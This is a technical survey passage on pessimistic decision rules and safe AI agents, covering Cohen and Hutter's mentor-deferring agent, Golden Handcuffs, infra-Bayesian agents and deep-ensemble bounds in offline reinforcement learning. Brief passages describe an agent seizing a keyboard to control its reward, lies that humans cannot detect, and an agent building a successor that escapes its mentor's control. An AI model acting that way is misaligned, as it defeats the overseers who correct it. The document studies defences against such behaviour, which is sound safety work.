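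Bayesian rules with a single prior are dynamically consistent too, but the posterior needs a good prior to be reliable. Suppose the true values of new options follow $N(-1,1)$, and each option has one observation $x$ with noise of standard deviation one. An agent with the correct prior, one with the prior $N(0,1)$ and one with the frequentist bound $x-1.645$ all aim for a failure probability of 5%. Their bounds exceed the true value this often:

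| Observation | Correct prior | Prior centred at 0 | Frequentist bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 17% | 1% |
| 0 | 5% | 17% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 17% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| All observations | 5% | 17% | 5% |

The frequentist bound holds at its stated rate overall, but it fails most often after high estimates, which are the ones that lead an agent to choose an option. If the prior is wrong, the posterior quantile fails too often after every observation, and no single observation is enough to show that the prior is wrong.

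A frequentist can add that filling in the separate rows of this table requires knowing how the true values are distributed, while the 5% in the last row holds for any distribution. A record of 200 similar options would show that the prior is wrong, but an agent facing a new kind of option has no such record.

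## What does each form of pessimism guarantee for an agent that must avoid unprecedented harm?

An agent that acts for a long time may face options unlike any in its records, and some of them may do irreversible damage. Logged data contain little information about untried options, so a guarantee against such harm has to come from another source, such as a prior, an assumption that similar situations have similar results, or a helper who knows what is safe.

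*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that has a prior and a helper. The paper proves that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers don't know how to define that event.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

The agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward given the whole history so far. Ambiguity sets for known state spaces would not be enough here, because in a complex world the agent may never see the same state twice. Each world-model has a positive prior probability, which the agent updates by Bayes' theorem. At each step the agent does three things:

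1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case return over this set.
3. It decides whether to let a mentor choose the action. The mentor is a human or a policy that people already trust. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and works out what the mentor would earn. It defers if this exceeds its own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

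Deferring also provides the exploration that a pessimistic agent would avoid on its own.

In this hybrid design, the agent uses the posterior to select a credible set of models, then assumes the worst case within that set, regardless of the models' probabilities.

### A case with three models

Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A bold action is worth 1 in the first, 0.6 in the second and −10 in the third, while deferring is worth 0.5 in all of them. (This is a simplification, since Cohen and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their deferral rule is partly random.)

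At $\beta=0.95$ the agent needs only the first two models, because their weights total 0.98. The worst case of the bold action under these models is 0.6, so the agent acts. At $\beta=0.99$ it needs all three models, which lowers the worst case to −10, so it defers.

A posterior quantile leads to the same decisions here, since it is 0.6 at $\delta=0.05$ and −10 at $\delta=0.01$. But the two criteria can disagree, because the set depends on how one divides the possibilities into models. Suppose the catastrophic model has probability 0.04 and the model worth 0.6 has probability 0.06. At $\beta=0.95$ the set leaves out the catastrophic model, and the agent acts. Splitting the 0.06 model into two models of 0.03 that differ only in an irrelevant detail makes the catastrophic model the second most probable, so it enters the set and the agent defers. The 5% posterior quantile is 0.6 in both cases.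 When the criteria disagree, the set is always the more cautious one, because the models it leaves out have a total probability below $1-\beta$.

Neither criterion accounts for how bad the excluded outcomes are. In the original case, at $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic agent would still act if the third model's value were −30 or −1,000,000. The greedy rule acts when that value is −10, which gives an expected value of 0.75, but defers when it is −30, which gives 0.35. A pessimistic rule can therefore be less cautious than the greedy rule about harms that are less likely than the pessimistic rule's failure probability.

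### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter's first result is that, with probability one, the expected future reward of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to an error that shrinks to zero, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor, as in an example where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time for any $\beta$.

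The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't limit how long this takes. It also compares the two policies from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can satisfy the theorem if the mentor could do no better from there.

The second result is about safety. Let $E$ be an event that depends on the history and the latest action, and let $w(\mu)$ be the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. Over the agent's whole lifetime,

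$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. If the mentor would never cause $E$ either, then with at least this probability $E$ never happens through any action.

Both results assume that the true world-model is in the agent's class, that its prior probability is positive, and that the agent computes its posterior and worst cases exactly. The safety result has two further conditions:

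- The class contains every world-model that a program can run within some chosen limits on time and memory.
- A program can check whether $E$ has just happened within slightly tighter limits.

The reward result requires the mentor's policy to be among the agent's models of the mentor, and the true rewards to stay above some positive minimum.

### Why the proof works

The proof compares the true model with a twin:

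1. The twin, $\mu_E$, makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. A program that can run $\mu$ and check for $E$ can also run the twin, so the twin is in the class. The constant $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability divided by that of $\mu$.
2. Until $E$ happens, both models give every observation the same probability, so no data can separate them. The twin's posterior probability stays at exactly $c_E$ times that of $\mu$.
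3. The posterior probability of the true model is unlikely ever to fall far. By Doob's inequality, the chance that it ever falls to a fraction $x$ of its prior value is at most $x$.
4. If the twin's posterior probability is above $1-\beta$, the set must contain the twin. Any policy that would cause $E$ now then has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses a policy with a positive worst case or, if there is none, defers.

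The bound follows by setting $x=(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$ in the third step.

The same proof works for an agent that maximises a posterior quantile at $\delta=1-\beta$ and defers when the best quantile is zero. If the twin has a posterior probability above $\delta$, any policy that would cause $E$ now has a quantile of zero. The safety theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the hybrid to a posterior quantile, although Cohen and Hutter prove the reward theorem only for the hybrid.

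The theorem holds for a fixed true world, so it gives a Bayesian agent a frequentist guarantee. Unlike a confidence bound's guarantee, this one weakens as the prior probability of the true world shrinks.

### A set of models that fit well enough

The inequality in the third step also gives a purely frequentist set of models. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true model never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability. Suppose an agent keeps every model whose posterior probability is at least $\delta$ times its prior probability. Then, for any true model in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains that model at every step.

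If the three models in the example had equal priors, the 95% confidence set would keep every model with a posterior probability of at least 0.0167. The catastrophic model has a posterior probability of 0.02, so the set would include it and the agent would defer, whereas the Bayesian set at $\beta=0.95$ allowed the agent to act.

This set gives a much stronger guarantee against unprecedented events. The twin fits the data exactly as well as the true model, so the set contains both or neither, however small $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is therefore never the first to cause any event. But taking a particular action after exactly this history is also an event that has never happened. If the class contains twins for such events, every action has a worst case of zero and the agent always defers.

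A prior allows the agent to act. If it favours simple models, it gives some weight to "reward stops if anyone pushes the red button" and almost none to "reward stops if the agent sends this particular email at 3:42 on a Tuesday". The Bayesian set can keep the first model and leave out the second, but a test of fit alone can't distinguish them before either event happens.

Ordinary confidence bounds have a milder version of this problem. If a harm has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about $3/n$. The bound is 1 for an action nobody has tried, about 0.003 after 1,000 safe trials, and below one in a million only after about three million safe trials.

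One alternative to a prior is to assume that similar situations are similarly safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that if a mentor approved an action for one input, the action is probably safe for a nearby input too. The agent then needs only a measure of distance between inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work to agents that must also earn high reward. The approach depends on the distance measure reflecting what makes a situation dangerous, and the measure may place a new kind of danger close to a familiar situation.

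### Would a safe agent ever do anything?

The safety bound is only useful when the agent is extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001. At $\beta=0.99$ the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a failure probability below 5%, $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter note that a period of mentor-led actions could raise the agent's probability for the true model before the agent starts to act. If it rose to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999975 would be enough. But nobody can compute these numbers for a real environment, so designers could not know which $\beta$ they need.

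michaelcohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a forum post by the paper's first author, acknowledges the difficulty. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, took this to mean that the agent might always defer. Strictly, the reward theorem rules that out for any $\beta$ below 1 if its assumptions hold. But the theorem would also be satisfied if the agent deferred for a million years first.

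Cohen and Hutter reply that people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen, so an agent with $\beta=0.99$ should outperform a human mentor. This is plausible, but in the example above 0.99 is far too low for the safety theorem to apply. If the agent does little more than its mentor would, imitation may be the simpler choice. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) proves that an upper limit on the probability that the demonstrator causes an event implies an upper limit on the probability that the imitator causes it.

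Some important dangers may need much less pessimism. Suppose an agent has two theories about its reward. In one, reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other, on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. Under the second theory, the agent could get high reward by seizing the keyboard. Both theories fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the keyboard, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, any $\beta$ of 0.6 or more keeps both theories. Seizing the keyboard then has a low worst-case reward, because it would not satisfy the operators.

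Bengio and colleagues tested the drawbacks of caution with a filter that blocks actions whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit. The agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in "death" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. The cautious filter used the highest harm probability under any sufficiently plausible theory. A parameter $\alpha$ set how plausible a theory had to be, and a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005.

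Across 10,000 episodes per setting, filters with $\alpha$ near zero blocked almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the filter did about as well as one that averaged the harm probability over the posterior. With a strict enough limit, the averaging filter had no deaths. However, the experiment drew the truth from the agent's own prior, which is where averaging should work best.

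### When the prior underrates a catastrophe

A Bayesian guarantee fails if the prior gives too little weight to the model that matters. If the prior odds of the third model in the example had been a tenth as high, its posterior probability would be about 0.002, and the agent would act even at $\beta=0.99$. More data would not correct this if the models disagree only about the bold action, which nobody has tried.

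*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximises ordinary expected value, as the greedy rule does, but whose prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has, by its own beliefs, little to gain and much to lose from a novel action. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer.

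If the posterior probability of "reward $-L$ forever" is $p$, the expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. This is −1 or less once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, so if $L$ is about two billion, a probability of one in a billion triggers deferral. The prior favours short programs, so if a $K$-bit program can recognise an event, the prior assigns roughly $2^{-K}$ of its weight to disaster following that event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is never the first to cause the event if $L\ge2^{K+C}$, where $C$ is a constant. Their bound does not depend on the prior probability of the true environment.

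The reward result also has a proven rate. Over the first $T$ steps, the agent is nearly as good as its best mentor in all but a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. But each extra bit in the description of the event doubles both the required $L$ and the upper limit on how often the agent defers for safety. With $K+C=30$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior probability of $2^{-100}$ for the truth, this limit is about 7 trillion steps, though the actual number could be far lower.

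Only the reward result assumes that the true environment is in the class, since the safety proof works for any history. But the assumption is in effect needed again for some events, because the safety guarantee covers only events that are recognisable at the moment of the action. "The agent has just pushed the red button" is simple, but "the agent has just done something that will probably kill everyone next year" requires a prediction, so a program that recognises such actions must contain an adequate model of the relevant part of the world. Cohen's forum post raises the same problem for the earlier agent, because an event of this kind may be too complex for the theorem even if the final disaster is easy to recognise.

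Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. The agent isn't computable, and it avoids good novelty as well as bad, so it may never produce an outcome its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

### An adversary that picks the worst plausible model

*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a version that standard training methods could approximate. Developers train a second system, the adversary, to produce a world-model. This model must fit the observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model, with an optional penalty for complexity. Within that limit, the adversary makes the agent's reward as low as possible. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model, where it can try new actions without real consequences.

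The main example is lying. Developers supply training data in which every lie gets the lowest reward. The most probable model may be one in which only detectable lies are punished, but a model in which all lies are punished also fits the data. If the adversary chooses the second model, the agent learns to avoid even lies that no human would catch. The argument depends on the second model being simple enough to stay within the limit, just as Cohen and Hutter's theorem depends on $c_E$.

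The tolerance plays the role of $\beta$. If a model's loss is minus the natural logarithm of its posterior probability, which combines fit with a penalty for complexity, then in the three-model example the second model's loss is 2.4 above the best model's and the third's is 3.8 above. The agent acts with a tolerance of 3 and defers with a tolerance of 4.

A tolerance can exclude dangerous models that a credible set would include. Suppose the best model has a probability of 0.90, and 1,000 catastrophic models have 0.0001 each. Each catastrophic model's loss is 9.1 above the best model's, so a tolerance of 4 excludes them all, even though their combined probability is 10%. Cohen and Hutter's set at $\beta=0.95$ would contain about 500 of them. An adversary may also fail to find the worst model within the tolerance, which makes the agent's estimate too optimistic. Using neural networks in place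 of an exact posterior also adds errors.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* concedes that the agent can't act if the adversary always finds a plausible way for things to go wrong. It suggests adding data showing that some actions are safe, or being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. It also argues that doing too little is a much better failure than causing a catastrophe. That argument is reasonable when inaction is safe, but inaction isn't safe for an agent that is already flying a plane.

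### If the true model is not in the class

The real world contains the agent itself, along with people and other systems that may be at least as complex, so no class of models the agent can use is likely to include an exact description of it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version of this problem with two players, each learning the other's strategy. If each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, the strategy that learns well against that class may lie outside it, in which case at least one player's assumption is false.

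Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that weakens the assumption by letting a hypothesis give a convex set of probability distributions for each action, rather than exact probabilities. The environment may choose any distribution in the set at each step, even in response to the agent's past actions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can predict objects with fixed probabilities but can only predict people's behavior within limits. The value of an action under a hypothesis is its worst case over the set.

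The agent still needs at least one true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can describe the environment only partially. Adding the hypothesis that anything may happen trivially meets this requirement, but guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's set of models, the set within a hypothesis does not shrink as data arrive. The agent learns which hypothesis holds, but never which of the possibilities it allows will occur.

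Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. In a linear version of the problem, they prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. Kosoy and Pathak find a special case in which an efficient algorithm achieves this rate, and show that several small generalisations are NP-hard. These results do not protect against irreversible harm, because they assume that each round offers the same guaranteed reward whatever happened before.

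Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Its update rule tracks the reward the agent would have received in cases that an observation has ruled out, which preserves the dynamic consistency that Lim and Park found that minimax regret lacks.

One experiment had two options, with success rates known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first. The experiment compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme pair of rates, but Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose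 the second option.

The other experiment is closer to the problem of unprecedented harm. One option paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents had a prior probability for a risky world. The results for agents that maximised their estimated value were:

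| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better than the Bayesian agent only where the Bayesian prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, it gave up about 39 units of reward per run to avoid catastrophes that reduced the Bayesian agent's reward by about 15 units on average.

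The Bayesian agent's failure also required a prior that made risky worlds too improbable. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent takes the trapped option, which lowers that option's average reward from 0.7 to −9.3. Once a Bayesian agent knows which option pays more often, it prefers the trapped one only if it puts the probability of a risky world below 4%. A prior probability of 5% would therefore also have made it cautious, at least until a long run of safe results lowered its estimate. The infra-Bayesian agent does not need a probability for risky worlds, but its designers had to include those worlds among its hypotheses.

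## Can an ensemble of neural networks stand in for the posterior?

Most of the Bayesian agents described so far compute an exact posterior. Nobody can do this for a neural network with millions of weights, so designers often use a deep ensemble instead, which is a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They treat the networks' predictions as draws from a posterior and use a low value among them as the cautious estimate.

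### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe:

1. Give each of five networks its own random starting weights.
2. Train every network on the full dataset, shuffled differently each time. Network $i$ predicts an average outcome $\mu_i$ and a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each input.
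3. Treat the networks as equally likely and mix their predictions.

With $N$ networks and an overall mean $\bar\mu$, the variance of the mixture is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the noise the networks predict in a single outcome. The second is how much their predictions of the average outcome differ. The second term is the relevant one for a pessimistic rule, because the rule compares the average values of options.

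Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, which would imitate the variation between datasets that a frequentist cares about. Performance got worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. So in the standard method, the networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. They call the method non-Bayesian.

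One of its tests shows how much raw disagreement can understate prediction error. Five networks were trained to predict the release years of songs, giving only an average for each song. Intervals based on their disagreement should have contained 80% of the test outcomes but contained 20%. If the errors were normally distributed, their spread was about five times as large as the disagreement. Part of this gap is expected, because disagreement leaves out the noise in individual outcomes. Networks that also predicted the noise were well calibrated, but that doesn't show that their disagreement about averages was the right size.

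### When the spread matches a posterior

Suppose a model has one weight per option, which is its predicted value. Training moves the weights of logged options to their observed averages and leaves the weight of an untried option where it started. If the starting weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so do the ensemble's predictions for the untried option, which is exactly that option's posterior under a standard normal prior. But if an engineer reduces the starting standard deviation to 0.1 to make training more stable, the ensemble's uncertainty about every untried option also becomes ten times smaller.

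Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, which makes their spread possible to calculate. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to explain why an ordinary ensemble is still not a posterior. Take a single logged input $x_1$ with outcome $y$. A wide network that starts as the random function $f_0$ ends up predicting

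$$f(x)=f_0(x)+c\,\big[y-f_0(x_1)\big],\qquad c=\frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another. The result is a posterior draw only if the covariance of the starting functions is proportional to $\Theta$. In an ordinary network it isn't, because the starting covariance equals only the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$, and training also changes the earlier layers, which contribute the rest.

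For example, let the starting predictions at $x$ and $x_1$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let $\Theta$ be 2 at each input and 1.2 between them. Then $c$ is 0.6 and the ensemble's standard deviation at $x$ is 0.63. The Bayesian posterior standard deviation would be 0.60 if the prior covariance were that of the starting functions, and 1.13 if it were $\Theta$. The ensemble's average prediction, $0.6y$, equals the posterior mean under the $\Theta$ prior, but its standard deviation is little more than half that posterior's.

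He et al. fix this by adding to each network a random function that stays fixed during training. The function supplies the missing variance, so every network starts as a draw from the prior with covariance $\Theta$. If outcomes are noiseless, each trained network is then an exact draw from the posterior in the limit of infinite width. For noisy outcomes, the designer must also add random noise to each network's training targets and penalize its weights.

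### A prior that nobody chose

The repaired ensemble's prior is a normal distribution over functions, with mean zero and covariance $\Theta$. The number of layers, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights determine $\Theta$. Engineers usually choose these to make training stable and predictions accurate, and rarely to express a belief about untried options.

A prior mean of zero can also be a mistake. If option values range from −10 to 0, zero is the best possible value. With a prior standard deviation of 1, an untried option unlike anything in the log has a 5% quantile of about −1.6, so it ranks above a well-tested option worth −4. Centring the outcomes before training would make the untried option look average, which may still rate it too highly.

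In the wide limit, the spread also depends only on which inputs are in the log, so surprising outcomes do not increase it. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, consider a network trained to match a second, random network on the logged inputs, without using any outcomes. They prove that, in the wide limit, half the trained network's average squared error follows the same distribution as the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble.

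The same theorem shows that a few networks give an imprecise estimate of the ensemble's spread. With five networks, the estimated standard deviation falls between 0.42 and 1.54 times its true value in 90% of ensembles. With 100 networks, the range is 0.88 to 1.12. A rule that chooses the highest cautious estimate among many actions will tend to choose actions whose spread was underestimated.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, cast doubt on the Bayesian reading from another direction. They study models that combine $D$ random features and have enough of them to fit all $n$ training cases exactly. The variance between such models equals the expected squared change in a prediction if one made the model infinitely wide. If the features are normally distributed, it is also proportional to a Bayesian posterior variance,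 but with a factor of $1/(D-n-1)$. With six training cases, going from 200 features to 2,000 divides the variance by about ten, although the data are the same. With the features common in neural networks, even the proportionality fails. (The spread in the wide-network theory doesn't vanish in this way because those networks start as random functions, while the trained weights here in effect start at zero.)

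### Reading a cautious estimate off an ensemble

The simplest cautious estimate is the lowest prediction. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) applies it to critics, which are networks that predict the return from taking an action and then following a policy. If the critics' predictions are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of $N$ averages

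$$\mu-c(N)\,\sigma,$$

where $c(N)$ is 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Adding critics therefore increases the penalty. The paper interprets the minimum as a "lower confidence bound", but this relation doesn't guarantee any coverage.

Other methods take the $k$-th lowest prediction, or the mean minus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose the truth and the $N$ members' predictions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $N+1$ numbers is equally likely. The truth is then below the lowest prediction with probability $1/(N+1)$, which is 9% for 10 members and 5% for 19. It is below the $k$-th lowest with probability $k/(N+1)$, so the second lowest of 39 also gives 5%. If the draws are also normal, the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the mean minus 2.34 standard deviations with five members, 1.92 with ten and 1.67 with 100.

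Weather forecasters use nearly the same condition to define a reliable ensemble. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) defines an ensemble as reliable if its members and the outcome can be treated as independent draws from the same distribution. Draws from a correct posterior meet this condition on average over the prior, but ordinary deep ensembles generally don't.

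Option A had 9 successes in 10 trials. In a model with one weight per option, every ensemble member learns to predict 0.90 for it, so the lowest prediction is also 0.90, however many members there are. The posterior quantile under a uniform prior was 0.636. With this ensemble, the pessimistic rule makes the same choices as the greedy rule. Posterior draws are also based on shared data, but the posterior is wide enough to allow for an unlucky sample. The spread from different starting weights is not wide enough for that, unless the designer adds noise to the targets, as He and colleagues do.

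Members also share an architecture, so they may miss the same pattern or extrapolate in the same wrong direction. To see how much a common error matters, let the members vary around a common centre with standard deviation 1, and let the truth vary around the same centre with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 5. The truth then falls below every member this often:

| Members | Truth varies as much as members | Twice as much | Five times as much |
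|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 23% | 38% |
| 19 | 5% | 19% | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 31% |

Adding members helps little if the common error is large. Going from 10 to 100 members divides the failure rate by nine in the first column but only lowers it from 38% to 31% in the last.

### Shared and independent training targets

Sequential problems add a difficulty, because critics learn partly from their own predictions. The training target for a logged step is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the predicted value of the next step. For years, researchers most commonly computed one cautious target from the whole ensemble and trained every critic on it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that shared targets can make estimates too high.

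Their argument also uses very wide networks. Collect the critics' values for the next steps in the log into a vector. Each critic has a random part $u_i$ left over from its starting weights, and a matrix $C$ gives the effect of each training target on each prediction. With logged rewards $R$, the two versions converge to these cautious estimates:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{independent targets:}\quad&(I-\gamma C)^{-1}CR-\mathrm{sd}\big[(I-\gamma C)^{-1}u_i\big],\\ \text{shared targets:}\quad&(I-\gamma C)^{-1}CR-(I-\gamma C)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sd}[u_i].\end{aligned}$$

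The first term is the estimate without pessimism. With independent targets, each critic uses its own prediction for the next step, and the penalty is a standard deviation, which can't be negative. With shared targets, the matrix multiplies standard deviations already computed. If $C$ has negative entries, the result can be negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

Suppose all rewards are zero, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and raising the target for step 2 by one unit lowers the prediction for step 1 by 0.8. No other target affects either prediction. The random parts have standard deviations of 0.2 for step 1 and 1 for step 2. The shared cautious value of step 2 is −1, so the target for step 2 is −0.5, which raises the prediction for step 1 by 0.4. Subtracting the penalty of 0.2 leaves a cautious estimate of +0.2 for step 1, which is higher than the estimate of zero without pessimism. With independent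 targets and uncorrelated random parts, the cautious estimate would be −0.45.

Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear models on random data to test whether this could happen without a hand-picked matrix. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, with 30 numbers for the state and 30 for the action. In 221 of 1,000 runs, the intended penalty acted as a bonus for at least one next step in the log. The share of estimates affected could be much smaller, because a single bonus was enough for a run to count. The data also had none of the structure of a real task.

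The benchmarks suggest that the choice matters in practice too. Their method, MSG, trains critics on independent targets and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. In the antmaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, using a log of runs along other paths. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert:

| Maze and log | MSG, 64 critics | MSG, 4 critics | IQL | CQL |
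|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 89.6 | 83.0 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 88.6 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| Large, play | 72.6 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 15.8 |
| Large, diverse | 71.4 | 58.2 | 47.5 | 14.9 |

IQL and CQL were leading methods at the time. Switching to shared targets, which changed only two lines of code, made the ensemble fail completely on the antmaze tasks at both sizes. On easier walking and running tasks, an ensemble of four critics with a shared minimum did as well as MSG, but increasing it to 64 critics sharply lowered scores on 7 of 12 datasets. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights require less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes.

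These results support using independent targets, but they don't show that the ensemble's spread matches a posterior's. MSG subtracted 4 or 8 standard deviations, and Ghasemipour and colleagues report the best setting for each task. If the spread were that of a normal posterior, subtracting 4 standard deviations would mean a failure probability of about 1 in 30,000. In three of the four mazes in the table, the best version with 64 critics also had an extra term that lowers the value of actions outside the log. Independent targets don't make the critics' errors independent, because the critics all learn from the same log.

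### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles are still standard in offline reinforcement learning, but often they are not used to estimate quantiles. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty by the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. This resembles the noise term in the mixture formula more than the disagreement between members. The paper cautions that such estimates may not match the true dynamics far from the logged data, and that penalties based on them need careful tuning. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that ensembles and Bayesian methods only partly correct overconfident predictions about unfamiliar actions.

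In the two-option test by Ni and colleagues, the predictions of NEUBAY's learned models differed about ten times as much for the option missing from the log as for the logged one. The disagreement identified the unfamiliar option, but its size came from the training setup, not from anyone's belief about that option's success rate. Cutting the ensemble from 100 models to 20 lowered the average score on 12 walking and running datasets from 80.1 to 71.6, and cutting it to 5 lowered the score to 65.9. The posterior-sampling method of Lin and colleagues also draws its models from a pool of 100.

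A method from June 2026 replaces the single quantile with a mixture. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, object that the $k$-th lowest of $N$ models ignores all the others and allows only a few levels of caution. Their alternative, PhyB, has three steps:

1. Draw ten models at random from a larger pool trained on the log.
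2. For each state and action, keep the five models that predict the lowest value $q$ for the next step.
3. Average these five predictions with weights proportional to $e^{-q/\lambda}$, where $\lambda=0.33$.

If the ten predictions are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, the minimum is 0.10, the mean is 0.55 and PhyB's estimate is 0.24. The weights depend on the units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten changes PhyB's estimate to 1.05, close to the new minimum of 1.0, instead of 2.4.

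The paper misleadingly calls the resulting distribution a posterior. Bayes' theorem gives more weight to models that fit the data better, while PhyB gives more weight to models that predict low values. The data affect this distribution only through the training of each model. PhyB is better understood as a smooth version of the $k$-th lowest prediction.

PhyB's lower-bound guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The theorem assumes that the true model is probably among the ten. Even an accurate network is not the true model, although the paper describes the assumption as easy to satisfy with accurate models and a large pool. Even if the true model is included, the theorem allows the estimate to exceed the true return by $\lambda\gamma\ln k/(1-\gamma)$ on average, where $k$ is the number of models kept. With $k=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 53 units of reward. In the example with ten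 predictions, if the true model is the one that predicts 0.1, PhyB's estimate of 0.24 is too high.

PhyB produces good policies, but high benchmark scores do not show that a method's lower bounds are valid. PhyB averaged 91.0 on 18 walking and running datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, an earlier method that concentrates on models near one quantile. Using one of PhyB's five models instead of their weighted average lowered the mean score on 12 of these datasets from 103 to 92. In a separate test on three datasets with a lot of expert data, the least pessimistic setting, which keeps all five sampled models, had the highest scores.

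### Checking the bound on held-out data

An ensemble bound has neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist guarantee by default. Its spread usually matches no posterior, and nothing in the training ensures coverage. A designer can, however, measure how often the bound fails on held-out data, meaning cases kept out of training:

1. Hold out whole episodes or whole users, because records from the same one tend to have similar errors.
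2. Compute the cautious estimate for each held-out case and count how often the true value is lower.
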